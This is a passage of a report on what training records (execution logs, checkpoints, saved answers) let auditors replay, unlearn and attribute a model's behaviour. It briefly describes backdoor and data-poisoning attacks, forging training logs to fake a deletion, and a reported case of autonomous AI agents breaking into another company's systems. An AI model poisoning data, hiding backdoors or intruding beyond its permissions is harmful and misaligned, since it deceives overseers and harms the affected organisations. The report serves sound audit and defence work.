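# Which records should be kept during training so that a machine learning model can be audited later

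## What does a training run discard, and what might an auditor ask of it later?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how wrong its outputs are, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Each repetition produces many intermediate results, most of which the program uses for a fraction of a second and then overwrites. At the end, the developer has a file of weights, some charts and perhaps a few copies of the model saved during training.

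That is enough to use the model, but often too little to audit it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent evaluation based on evidence, typically against a standard fixed beforehand. Auditability covers whatever makes such an evaluation possible, including documentation, traceable data and access to logs. The paper rightly distinguishes auditability from explainability, since a model may be opaque even to its makers and still be auditable if the evidence exists. But according to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), investigators tend to find after a failure that the internal records are scattered across several tools or were never captured.

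Most of the debate about AI audits has been about access rather than records. When autonomous agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The paper's experiments vary how much model access, data and computing power an auditor gets, and it leaves logs and documentation for later work. But a company can grant access a year late, whereas it cannot hand over an intermediate result that its machines overwrote a moment after computing it.

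In this report, a *record* is anything a developer saves from a training run for later analysis, from a list of example identifiers to a full copy of the model. Which records are worth keeping depends on what a run produces and what auditors want to know.

### One step of training

The resources needed to keep a record depend on the size of the run, so we use an imaginary run as an example. The *example run* trains a language model, which predicts how a text continues, with 1 billion weights. The model is a stack of 24 blocks with a width of 2,048, meaning each block passes on 2,048 numbers for every position in the text. Each block contains seven weight matrices: four in the attention part, which moves information between positions, and three in the part that processes each position by itself. The training data are 1 million sequences of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one),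 and training uses each sequence once. Real models of this size are usually trained on far more text. Training takes 1,000 steps of 1,000 sequences each. That many sequences rarely fit in a processor's memory at once, so the program handles them in *microbatches* of 8, or 125 microbatches per step.

Each training step starts with a batch of sequences, here 1,000. The order of the sequences normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, and the same software will reproduce that order if it starts the generator from the same number, called the seed. Developers generally keep the dataset, or a pointer to it, and a configuration file that may or may not contain the seed. The list of sequences used in each step often exists only in memory.

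The sequences then pass through the blocks. A layer's *activation* is the vector of numbers it produces for a given input, and the example run produces one for every token at every layer. The program keeps a microbatch's activations until it has calculated how to change the weights, then reuses the memory for the next 8 sequences. Hardly anyone routinely saves activations.

The model uses its last activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the *loss* measures how far off the prediction was. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program averages the losses over the batch and logs the average. It typically doesn't save the 1,000 separate losses, one per sequence, even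 though they would take up little space.

The *gradient* is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The gradient of a batch is an average over its sequences. A *per-example gradient* shows how one training example alone would move the weights, so it is the obvious thing to examine to find out which examples shaped the model. Ordinary training software never computes it separately, because the matrix multiplications add up the contributions of a whole microbatch at once, and the program then adds the 125 microbatch sums together. A developer who wants per-example gradients therefore has to do extra work to compute them before storing them. Many developers do log a summary, such as the gradient's length. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying training runs, goes further, recording 13 statistics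 of the loss, gradient and weights at each step, plus one gradient length for every layer it tracks.

Last, the optimizer changes the weights. The simplest rule, as Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues give it in *SoK* (2021), a survey of machine learning governance, is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

where wₜ stands for the weights at step t, gₜ for the gradient of the batch and η for the learning rate, a number that the developer tunes. Language models mostly train with more elaborate optimizers such as Adam, which also maintains two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. These are the optimizer's *moments*. The new weights overwrite the old.

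Every so often the program writes a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at one moment of training. The weights are enough to run the model, but to resume training exactly as before, the program needs a *full checkpoint*. This contains the whole *training state*: the weights, the moments, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place in the data. The checkpoints in *SciCheck* hold the weights, the optimizer state, the order of the batches and the state of the random changes that the program makes to training examples.

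Tracking software collects the other records that survive a training run. *yProv4ML* (2025), which describes one such library, sorts them into artifacts (model versions, checkpoints, source code), parameters that the developer sets once (learning rate, model size) and metrics that change during the run (loss, power consumption, processor use). These records suit an engineer who wants to compare runs, but almost all of them describe the run as a whole, and auditors often ask about single examples.

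### Four questions for an auditor

**Why did the model give this output?** Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which version of the model was live, with which settings and on whose approval, and it can find this in good deployment logs. But those logs don't show which of the old customer-service transcripts in the training data pushed the model towards this advice. Estimating how much each training example affected a given output is called *training data attribution*. Its methods compare activations or gradients, which the training run discards.

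**Did someone poison the training data, and with which examples?** *Data poisoning* means inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. An attack may make the model worse in general or cause particular mistakes. In a *backdoor* attack, the model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can add to any input, so tests on inputs without the trigger may not reveal the problem. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) advises engineers to ask what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. An auditor later needs to know which examples were bad and which models trained on them. Auditors need the same information when harmful data gets in without an attacker. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse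 material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that nobody could list all the generators derived from it.

**What private data did the model memorise or leak?** A model can memorise a credit card number from its training text and reproduce it when completing a sentence about credit cards, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe. *Membership inference* is a subtler leak, in which someone infers from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. If the data came from the patients of a cancer clinic, knowing that a person's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

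**Did the developer train the model as claimed?** Nguyen and colleagues consider three ways to cheat: training on forbidden data, tampering with an otherwise normal run, and skipping the training and submitting a made-up record of it. With conventional software, an outsider can compile the source code again and check that the result is identical to the published program. Retraining a model seldom reproduces its weights exactly, because processors may add numbers in a different order each time. This changes the rounding in the last digits, and the differences grow over many steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a hash, the short fingerprint that identifies a file, confirms that a checkpoint is the file the developer published but gives no information about how the developer made it. An attacker who controls the training machines can issue a backdoored model with valid certificates. A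 mismatch with a second run on clean machines would not reveal the attack, because an honest model would not match either.

### Choosing what to log

The idea of planning these records goes back to *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), the written report of a keynote talk. Papernot went through the principles that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for secure computer systems in the 1970s and asked what each would mean for machine learning. One of them, compromise recording, holds that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace elaborate measures to prevent it. This approach is attractive for models because the techniques that verify ordinary programs in advance do not carry over to them directly. It is also hard to apply, because researchers poorly understand how a model's training relates to its behaviour on new inputs.

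On this account, auditing means keeping good records and analysing them afterwards, and the first step in designing an audit system is to decide what to log. Papernot insisted that this decision follow from a stated security policy, a specification of what the system must and must not do. For example, a hospital that trains a model on patient files might have a policy that only the files of consenting patients may enter training. A list of the files used at each step would show whether it complied. But if the policy is that nobody should be able to tell from the model who was a patient, that list is close to useless as evidence and rather dangerous to keep. The hospital then needs records that establish a limit on how much any one file can have influenced the weights.

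Papernot found the matter easier for privacy because privacy has a formal definition. *Differential privacy* is a bound on how much any one example can change the distribution of the training result. A training algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single example, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or changing one person's data can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.72, and with ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little protection. A designer who starts from this inequality knows what must be provable from the log, and Papernot could point to training methods whose software already saved the information needed to calculate the privacy loss later.

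Integrity, the correctness of the model's behaviour, had nothing comparable. Papernot could state informally that the developer should implement the system correctly, and that it should solve the task it was designed for and only that task, with no backdoors or other corrupted logic. Turning this into a precise condition was, and largely remains, an open problem. The absence of backdoors, for example, would have to be shown for every trigger an attacker might have thought of, so no particular set of records would complete the proof, and a developer choosing what to log has to guess which attacks will come.

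The contrast needs two qualifications. Differential privacy is a property of the training algorithm, as Papernot pointed out, so a small ε limits what any run can reveal but does not measure what one finished model memorised about one patient. And part of integrity can be stated exactly, namely that these weights came from applying this procedure to these data. Nguyen and colleagues formalise this by requiring a verifier's check to accept honest training records with at least a stated probability and dishonest ones with at most a stated probability. Questions about odd outputs and poisoned data ultimately concern whether the finished model behaves well, and good behaviour still lacks a definition.

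Three years after the keynote, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including Papernot, observed that developers still mostly backed their claims by inspecting the model after training. They argued for collecting evidence during training.

### What an auditor can compute again

Even if nobody can say in advance which records an investigation will need, most training runs produce too much data to keep everything. McGraw and colleagues also warn, in discussing logs of user queries, that logging everything can create a serious privacy risk. When deciding whether to keep a record, it is more useful to ask whether someone could produce it later from something smaller.

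A *recomputable record* is one that an auditor can produce later from other saved material, so storing it saves time but adds no information. For example, anyone with the final weights and a training sequence can run the finished model again to get its activations on that sequence. But if the program shuffled the data with a seed that nobody wrote down, the order in which the million sequences entered the run is lost. An auditor cannot recover it from the final weights, and there are far too many possible orders to try.

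For many records, whether an auditor can recover them later depends on what else the developer kept. Suppose an auditor suspects the 437,112th sequence to enter the example run and wants its per-example gradient at that moment. The sequence belonged to step 438, and its gradient depends on the weights just before that step, which the optimizer then overwrote. If only the final weights survive, the auditor cannot compute the gradient. But suppose the developer also kept a full checkpoint from the end of step 400 and an *execution log*, a compact record of which examples the program used at each step, in what order, and with which random seeds and learning rate. The auditor can then *replay* the run, that is, carry out steps 401 to 437 again, and compute the gradient from the resulting weights. The original run never computed this gradient separately, so replay can supply evidence that the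 developer had no chance to save. Replay needs processors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes computing power for re-runs among the resources that auditors should have, along with tools for inspecting logs.

All this assumes that the replay follows the path of the original run. Nguyen and colleagues find that a few steps from a saved training state, with the same batches in the same order, do repeat up to small rounding differences. Cesarano and Monperrus hold that nobody can reconstruct a trained model's history after the fact, which would make the tracking software's record the only authoritative account. This seems right for a developer who kept only the final weights, but the replay finding makes it too strong as a general claim. However, Nguyen and colleagues' networks had between 100,000 and 500,000 weights, so the largest was 2,000 times smaller than the model in the example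 run.

Ojewale and colleagues' minimum list of records for organisations that train large general-purpose models includes a training configuration "sufficient to reproduce the run". Settings and seeds may not meet that standard, because the computed values also depend on the machines. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a new graphics driver that carries out one arithmetic routine differently, which can change how training proceeds.

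## What must be recorded so that a run can be repeated exactly, with or without some of its data?

An auditor may want to replay part of a training run exactly, and a developer may want to repeat a run without data that someone has withdrawn, to get the model that would have resulted if that data had never been used. Both need a record of everything that determined the result of each step, and the final weights and the dataset supply only part of it.

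### What the next step depends on

Of Adam's two moments, the running average of past gradients, m, sets the direction in which a weight moves. With a common setting, a step with gradient g updates m like this:

m_new = 0.9 · m_old + 0.1 · g

Suppose a weight has the same value and the same gradient, 0.1, in two runs, but m, the running average of its past gradients, is 0.2 in one run and −0.2 in the other. With a decay rate of 0.9, the new averages are 0.19 and −0.17, so the weight moves in opposite directions in the two runs. An auditor who has the weights but not m can't tell which way the weight moved in the real run.

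The learning rate usually rises at the start of training and then falls, so a replay also has to start at the right point in the schedule. Some models use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen activations during training, so a replay of their training needs the same random numbers. A mistake in the learning rate, the random numbers or the order of the data affects every later step.

### Why the same sum can give two answers

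Even with all of that in hand, a replay can drift away from the original because of rounding. Computers do most of this arithmetic in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. So the grouping matters:

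(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

Training programs usually add in a wider format, where the same effect appears further down the digits.

A gradient is a very long sum that a graphics processor (GPU) splits across thousands of parallel lanes. It then combines the partial results in an order that can change unintentionally. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes one cause, auto-tuning. Just before an operation, the software times several versions of the routine on the machine and picks the fastest, and different versions add in different orders. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, mentions another cause, atomic additions, where parallel lanes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Splitting the same layer across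 a different number of GPUs also changes the results, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. A computation is *deterministic* if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and *reproducible* if it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. The deterministic mode of a standard training framework is designed to ensure only determinism, and it doesn't always succeed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that language models can give varying outputs even with such settings switched on.

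Exact repetition is harder because hardware differs in more than the order of additions. Some processors compute a × b + c in one instruction and round once, while others use two instructions and round twice. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, so a developer who records the seed but not the generator may be unable to reproduce those numbers.

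### A run that anyone can repeat

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, trained the language model Open-1B with the goal that anyone could repeat any training step on their own machine and get identical bits. Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights in 24 blocks of width 2,048, nearly the same shape as the model in the example run. They trained it on 400 billion tokens, about 400 times as many as in the example run, using 48 H100 GPUs.

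To make arithmetic match across machines, Gensyn wrote a library that generally limits every machine to what the least capable one can do. It adds numbers in the same order on all hardware, always rounds a × b + c twice (after the multiplication and after the addition), and sets near-zero numbers to zero. It computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the random numbers don't depend on how the machine divides the work.

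Ordinary loading software gives each GPU its own portion of the data and its own random generator, so changing the number of GPUs changes the batches. Open-1B instead defines a single stream of 4,097-token windows, numbered from 0, before dividing it among GPUs. One random generator picks the source of the next document (web pages, code, mathematics), a second shuffles the files within each source, and a third shuffles the documents within each file. With R workers, worker r takes every window whose number leaves remainder r when divided by R. A single machine reading the stream from the start gets the same windows in the same order. Resuming midway requires only a small record containing the number of documents consumed from each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, the number of completed passes and the partly filled window. The order of the data can therefore be recomputed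 from the data files and the seed, which was 42.

To replay a step on one device, the auditor's program works through each of the 48 GPUs' shares in turn. It adds up their gradients in the same grouping as the cluster, in ascending order within each group of eight GPUs and then pairwise between groups. Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, including the optimizer's moments at full precision. During the run, the program also hashed the data, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step, so an auditor can find the first step at which a replay differs. Training ran in seven segments because of engineering problems. After each restart the program repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared their hashes with the earlier ones. The comparison is good evidence of determinism, though a restart on the same cluster doesn't test whether other hardware gives the same results.

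All this made training much slower. On the full cluster of six machines, Open-1B processed about 217,000 tokens a second, 5.2 times fewer than the 1,136,000 of an optimized version in PyTorch, the standard framework. This comparison understates the slowdown, because Open-1B did most of its multiplications with 8-bit integers, which are faster than the BF16 used by the PyTorch version. When both used BF16 on a single machine, the reproducible version was 12.2 times slower. Neither figure includes hashing, which took about 6 seconds a step, or 21.4% of the running time on six machines. With hashing on, as in the real run, Open-1B was 6.7 times slower than the PyTorch version. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs. The slow arithmetic also limited the training data to a tenth of what the comparable OLMo 2 1B used for pretraining,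 and Open-1B scored 25.4 on average across a set of benchmarks where OLMo scored 31.9.

Replay is slow too. At the per-GPU speed Open-1B reached on a single machine, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step. Replaying from one checkpoint to the last step before the next would take about a day, and repeating the whole run would take about 2.4 years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many independent auditors to check different steps.

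Most developers would find a fivefold slowdown unacceptable for a large model, but determinism on fixed hardware seems to slow training much less. DeepSeek uses deterministic routines throughout training, mainly because repeatable runs are easier to debug, and reports minimal overhead. A developer who can keep or rent the same type of GPU may need nothing more. However, GPUs and drivers go out of use within years, possibly before anyone asks for the audit.

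### Thirty-two bytes per microbatch

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, takes this cheaper route. He fixes the software and the type of GPU, switches on the deterministic settings, and logs whatever else determines the run. For each microbatch, the program writes one record of exactly 32 bytes:

| Field | Bytes | Use in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Tag for the identifiers | 8 | A short fingerprint of which examples the microbatch contained and in what order |
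| Random seed | 8 | Resets the random generators, so that every random draw repeats |
| Learning rate | 4 | Gives the exact value, so the replay doesn't have to work out the schedule |
| Optimizer step | 4 | Shows which update of the weights the microbatch contributed to |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Gives the number of examples, as a check on the shape of the data |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
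| Checksum | 4 | Reveals accidental damage to the record |

The list of examples cannot be recovered from the 8-byte tag, so the program stores the full list of identifiers in a separate file, the manifest. For the biggest model in the experiments, the manifest took 3.5 MB and the log 0.6 MB. Together, the two files came to between 0.019% and 0.2% of the size of one checkpoint.

X tested the log on three existing language models with 160 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion weights, which he trained further for 625 to 1,266 steps. Each time, a replay from the log reproduced every weight and the whole optimizer state bit for bit. However, each experiment ran on a single GPU, so there were no additions between GPUs. Gensyn had to do a good deal of work to put those additions in a fixed order. X makes no claim about full-scale pretraining on a cluster.

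The example run has 1,000 steps of 125 microbatches, so the execution log holds 125,000 records, which take 4 MB. One million 8-byte identifiers take another 8 MB, bringing the log to about 12 MB. A full checkpoint is a thousand times larger. It stores 4 bytes for each weight and 4 for each of the weight's two moments, which is 12 bytes per weight, or 12 GB in total. If the developer keeps the initial state and a checkpoint every 100 steps, the 11 checkpoints take 132 GB.

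Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage but reduces the computing time needed to recover a given state. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, an auditor who wants the state before a randomly chosen step has to replay about 50 steps on average, or 5% of the run. A checkpoint every 10 steps reduces this to about 5 steps but increases the storage to 1.2 TB.

Only an exact replay can recompute the checkpoints after the initial state, so if replay drifts, the intermediate states are lost unless the developer saves them. Saved checkpoints also help when the hardware has changed, because an auditor can restart from a true state every 100 steps, which gives rounding differences little time to grow. Relying on the 12 MB alone therefore seems unwise, even if it is enough in principle. The log is also useless without the data, because the identifiers have to lead to exactly the same tokens, prepared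 by the same tokenizer. X's program does not run if the fingerprints of the prepared data or the software versions have changed.

### Deleting data by replay

Suppose a patient withdraws a file that a model trained on. The developer uses the execution log to find where the file first entered the run, loads the last full checkpoint before that point, and replays the rest of the run without the file. Removing the influence of training data from a model is called *machine unlearning*. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues write in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) that they know of no exact method for neural networks that avoids retraining altogether.

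Repeating a run without a file leaves a gap in the microbatch, which X fills with a dummy sequence that has zero weight in the loss. All the other sequences keep their places, seeds and learning rates. The program also has to add up the losses in a microbatch instead of averaging them, since an average over seven sequences instead of eight would give each remaining sequence more influence than it had in the original run. If an update has no real data left, the program skips it, because Adam would otherwise change the weights using only its averages from earlier updates.

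A developer could also close the gaps by moving later sequences forward. This is a reasonable way to train without the file, but it produces a different model. When X trained the smallest model with a random 5% of the data removed both ways, the final weights differed. "The model trained without this data" could therefore mean more than one set of weights unless the developer specifies what happens to the gaps.

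With the rule fixed, deletion was exact. X first ran the zero-weight version with the original data still in storage, then replayed from a second copy of the data that lacked the deleted examples. The results matched bit for bit for all three models. The two programs shared most of their code, so a common bug could have gone unnoticed, but the experiment does show that the replay didn't need the deleted text. The log still contains identifiers for that text, and these identifiers may themselves be personal data.

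Deletion by replay is rarely cheap, because it has to start before the earliest deleted example. Suppose the run goes through T examples once and someone asks to delete m of them, scattered at random. The m deleted positions divide the remaining ones into m + 1 stretches, which by symmetry have the same expected length. Only the first stretch is safe to keep. If K is the position of the earliest deleted example, then

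E[K] = (T + 1) / (m + 1)

Even with a checkpoint immediately before K, the expected share of the run to repeat is

E[(T − K + 1) / T] = (T + 1)m / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m / (m + 1)

Deleting one example therefore means repeating half the run on average. Deleting twenty means repeating 95% of it, and deleting 203 means repeating 99.5%. These shares are somewhat larger with real checkpoints. In the example run, which has a checkpoint every 100 steps, one deletion means repeating 55% on average, and twenty mean repeating almost 99%. If the program goes through the data several times, the first use of the example always falls in the first pass, so with five passes a single deletion means repeating about 90% of the run.

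X reports that deleting a random 5% of the data from the 2.8-billion-weight model took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original training, which took 3,183. Deletion took less time when the deleted data came late in the run and close together. For one such request in the smallest model, the replay could start at step 750 and repeat only 41% of the steps. A developer who can guess which data people will withdraw could therefore put them at the end of the run, if that doesn't make the model worse. Otherwise it makes sense to collect requests and handle them together, since twenty took less than twice as long as one.

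Saving the change in the weights at every step and later subtracting the changes that involved the deleted data only approximates a run without that data, because the program computed all later gradients at weights that the deleted data had already changed. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe this method, known as amnesiac machine learning, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. For the example run, it would need up to 4 GB of storage a step, or 4 TB in total. Brimhall and colleagues tested a version of it and three other fast methods on a small image classifier, and could distinguish the models each method produced from models trained without the data.

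### Dividing the data beforehand

Another way to reduce the computation needed to delete an example is to limit how far its influence can spread. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between them. Within a shard, the model trains on one slice of the data, then on the first two slices together, and so on, and the program saves the weights before adding each new slice. The system's output is the majority vote of all the models.

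To delete an example, the developer takes the one model that trained on it, restores the state saved before training on the example's slice, and retrains from there without the example. With S shards and R slices per shard, this can be up to (R + 1)S / 2 times faster than retraining everything. The factor S comes from retraining only one of the S models, and the factor (R + 1)/2 applies if the example was in the last slice. With 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, the maximum speedup is 510 times.

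The measured gains were far smaller, because several requests usually affect several shards. With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining for 8 requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. In both cases accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests. Top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the correct label was among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data to learn a difficult task. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the drop to about 2 points, but SISA does not cover the data used in that earlier training. Splitting the data into shards also stops saving time once there are about three times as many requests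 as shards.

SISA needs different records from exact replay. Its guarantee is that after a deletion, the system should be as likely to end up with any given weights as if the example had never been there, so the developer can use new random numbers and doesn't have to reproduce any rounding. The developer must record the shard and slice of every example and keep many saved states. If the example run used 20 shards and 50 slices per shard, with models of the same size, it would produce 1,000 saved states, which take 4 TB for the weights alone. Using the system would also mean running 20 models instead of one. For a large language model, occasionally replaying almost the whole run may well be the better choice.

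### Why the weights cannot prove a deletion

After a deletion, the developer may want to convince the patient that the file is gone. Thudi and colleagues argued that the new weights are not enough to prove this. A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, and different examples can have the same average. If two examples have gradients of 1 and 3 for some weight, and two others have 0 and 4, either pair changes that weight by the same amount. In a real model, the averages would have to agree for every weight at once. But Thudi and colleagues proved that if two datasets come from the same source, the probability of finding batches that agree to within any given tolerance approaches 1 as the batches grow.

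A run that never used a particular file could, in principle, arrive at practically the same weights as a run that did. This is a serious problem for methods that count a deletion as successful when the weights are close to those of a retrained model, because a developer could meet that standard without changing the model.

The argument also applies to logs. A developer could keep all the original checkpoints but replace every logged batch that contained the file with another batch that has nearly the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*, and they did it by drawing many random batches from the remaining data and choosing the closest match. An auditor who repeats a step and attributes small differences to rounding may accept the forged log. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a developer can show at most that it ran a particular deletion algorithm, and that showing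 this requires outside scrutiny of the process.

Later work has weakened the second half of the argument. Suliman and colleagues measured how much the weights differ when someone repeats the same training step, and found that the errors left by forged batches were often several orders of magnitude larger. An auditor who sets the tolerance according to measured noise would catch those forgeries. Infinitely many batches may give exactly the right gradient, but most contain impossible data, such as pixels outside the permitted range, and Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) similarly concludes that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to imitate another one's gradient unless someone has engineered the data to do so.

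However, this defends only the log as evidence. Someone who has just the final weights has no steps to repeat and no errors to measure, so the first half of the argument stands. It also gives developers a further reason to make training reproducible, because when a replay matches bit for bit, the auditor can set the tolerance to zero, and existing forgeries fail. Whether a dishonest developer could still get a false log past an auditor depends partly on when the developer has to hand the log over.

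### When the run writes its own training data

Unlike the training examples discussed so far, those in *reinforcement learning* are created during the run. Developers use this method after pretraining to improve reasoning and tool use. The dataset contains only tasks. The model writes one or more answers to each task, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers. An execution log that lists only the tasks therefore leaves out most of what the model learned from.

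Answers recomputed later from a checkpoint and the seeds may differ from the originals, because text generation magnifies rounding differences. A change in the last digit of a probability can change which word the model generates. The rest of the answer then continues from that word and may receive a different score, so from that point the replay trains on different data.

Generation is also hard to repeat because the software processes many requests at once. The number of requests in the batch affects which routine the GPU uses, so an answer can depend on unrelated requests that arrived at the same moment. Engineers have tackled this with *batch-invariant* routines, which give the same result for a text whatever else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first implementation produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion weights,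 but reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, then cut that loss to about 34% and, with another project called slime, made a whole reinforcement learning run reproducible. *Detent* (2026) claims nearly normal speed by preventing the current batch from affecting which routine the software selects. If that holds up in general use, developers will have little reason not to make generation repeatable.

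Even then, there is a strong case for saving the answers. A million answers of 1,024 tokens would take about 4 GB, at 4 bytes a token. The probability that the model gave to each token when generating it is also worth saving, and would take another 4 GB. Developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* shows large differences between the probabilities that the two compute. The total, 8 GB, is still less than one full checkpoint of the example run. With the answers, probabilities and scores saved, an auditor can replay the updates like any other training, without generating anything.

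Some scores are easier to recompute than others. If a fixed program checks whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct, anyone can run it again on the saved answer. If another model gave the score, the auditor needs the weights of the version used at the time. Human raters' judgements, and the replies of any live website that the model visited during a task, are lost unless someone recorded them.

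Saved answers are enough to repeat a run as it happened, but not to delete data from it. If the developer removes a task, the weights change from that step on, and the model would have answered all the later tasks differently from the saved answers, which still reflect what it learned from the removed task. To repeat the run exactly without that task, the developer would have to generate new answers and score them again, which is impossible if the scores came from people or from a website that has since changed.

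## How far can a prediction be explained by similar training examples?

With an execution log and checkpoints, an auditor can find out what the model would have done without a particular training example. The example run has a million training examples, and testing each one means repeating about half the run, so the auditor must choose which ones to test. The obvious candidates are those that resemble the output. The auditor can compare their text, which requires only the training data, or their activations, which also requires the model.

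### Searching the corpus for the same words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, so anyone can check a model's answer against that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this within seconds. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on an index called a suffix array. The index takes the text that starts at each position in the corpus and lists the positions in the alphabetical order of those texts. If the corpus were "the cat sat on the mat", the order would be:

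1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
6. the mat

Suppose the model wrote "the cat ran". The program repeatedly halves the list to find where this phrase belongs, which is between entries 4 and 5. The entry that shares the longest beginning with the phrase must be one of these two, so the program compares only them and finds that the longest match is "the cat". Searching 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 halvings. The tool runs this search from every position in the answer in parallel.

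Most matches are stock phrases, so the tool keeps only those least likely to occur by chance. It estimates this likelihood by multiplying the frequencies of the tokens in each match. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It fetches up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing rare words with the query. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds on average, on a machine with 40 TB of solid-state disks and no GPUs. The index for the example run would need about 9 GB at the same ratio of disk to text. It is also a recomputable record, because anyone with the training data can rebuild it.

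When OLMo solved a combinatorics problem from an American mathematics competition, the tool found one line of the calculation word for word in the post-training data. The typical result is less impressive. A human expert rated the relevance of the retrieved documents from 0 to 3, and the top document for each answer averaged 1.90 before Liu and colleagues adjusted the settings.

Exact matching misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the tool scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how near the top it ranked the true source. The matches may also fall outside the part of the output that an auditor would most want to explain.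 *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found little copying overall. Of the copied tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself, though the decision was presumably also the shortest part.

The institute doesn't claim that a matching document caused the answer. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, one of the tool's developers, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

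### Searching by activations

Two texts can mean the same thing without sharing a phrase, and two photographs of the same object may have no pixels in common. A trained network often produces similar activations for such pairs, so comparing activations can reveal similarities that exact matching misses. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) presents a method based on this comparison for networks that classify inputs.

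After training, the program runs every training example through the finished network and stores the activations of each layer. When a new input arrives, the program computes its activations too, and at each layer it finds the k training examples whose activations point in the most similar direction. It then looks at the labels of these neighbours. For an input x and a possible label j, the nonconformity score is

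α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

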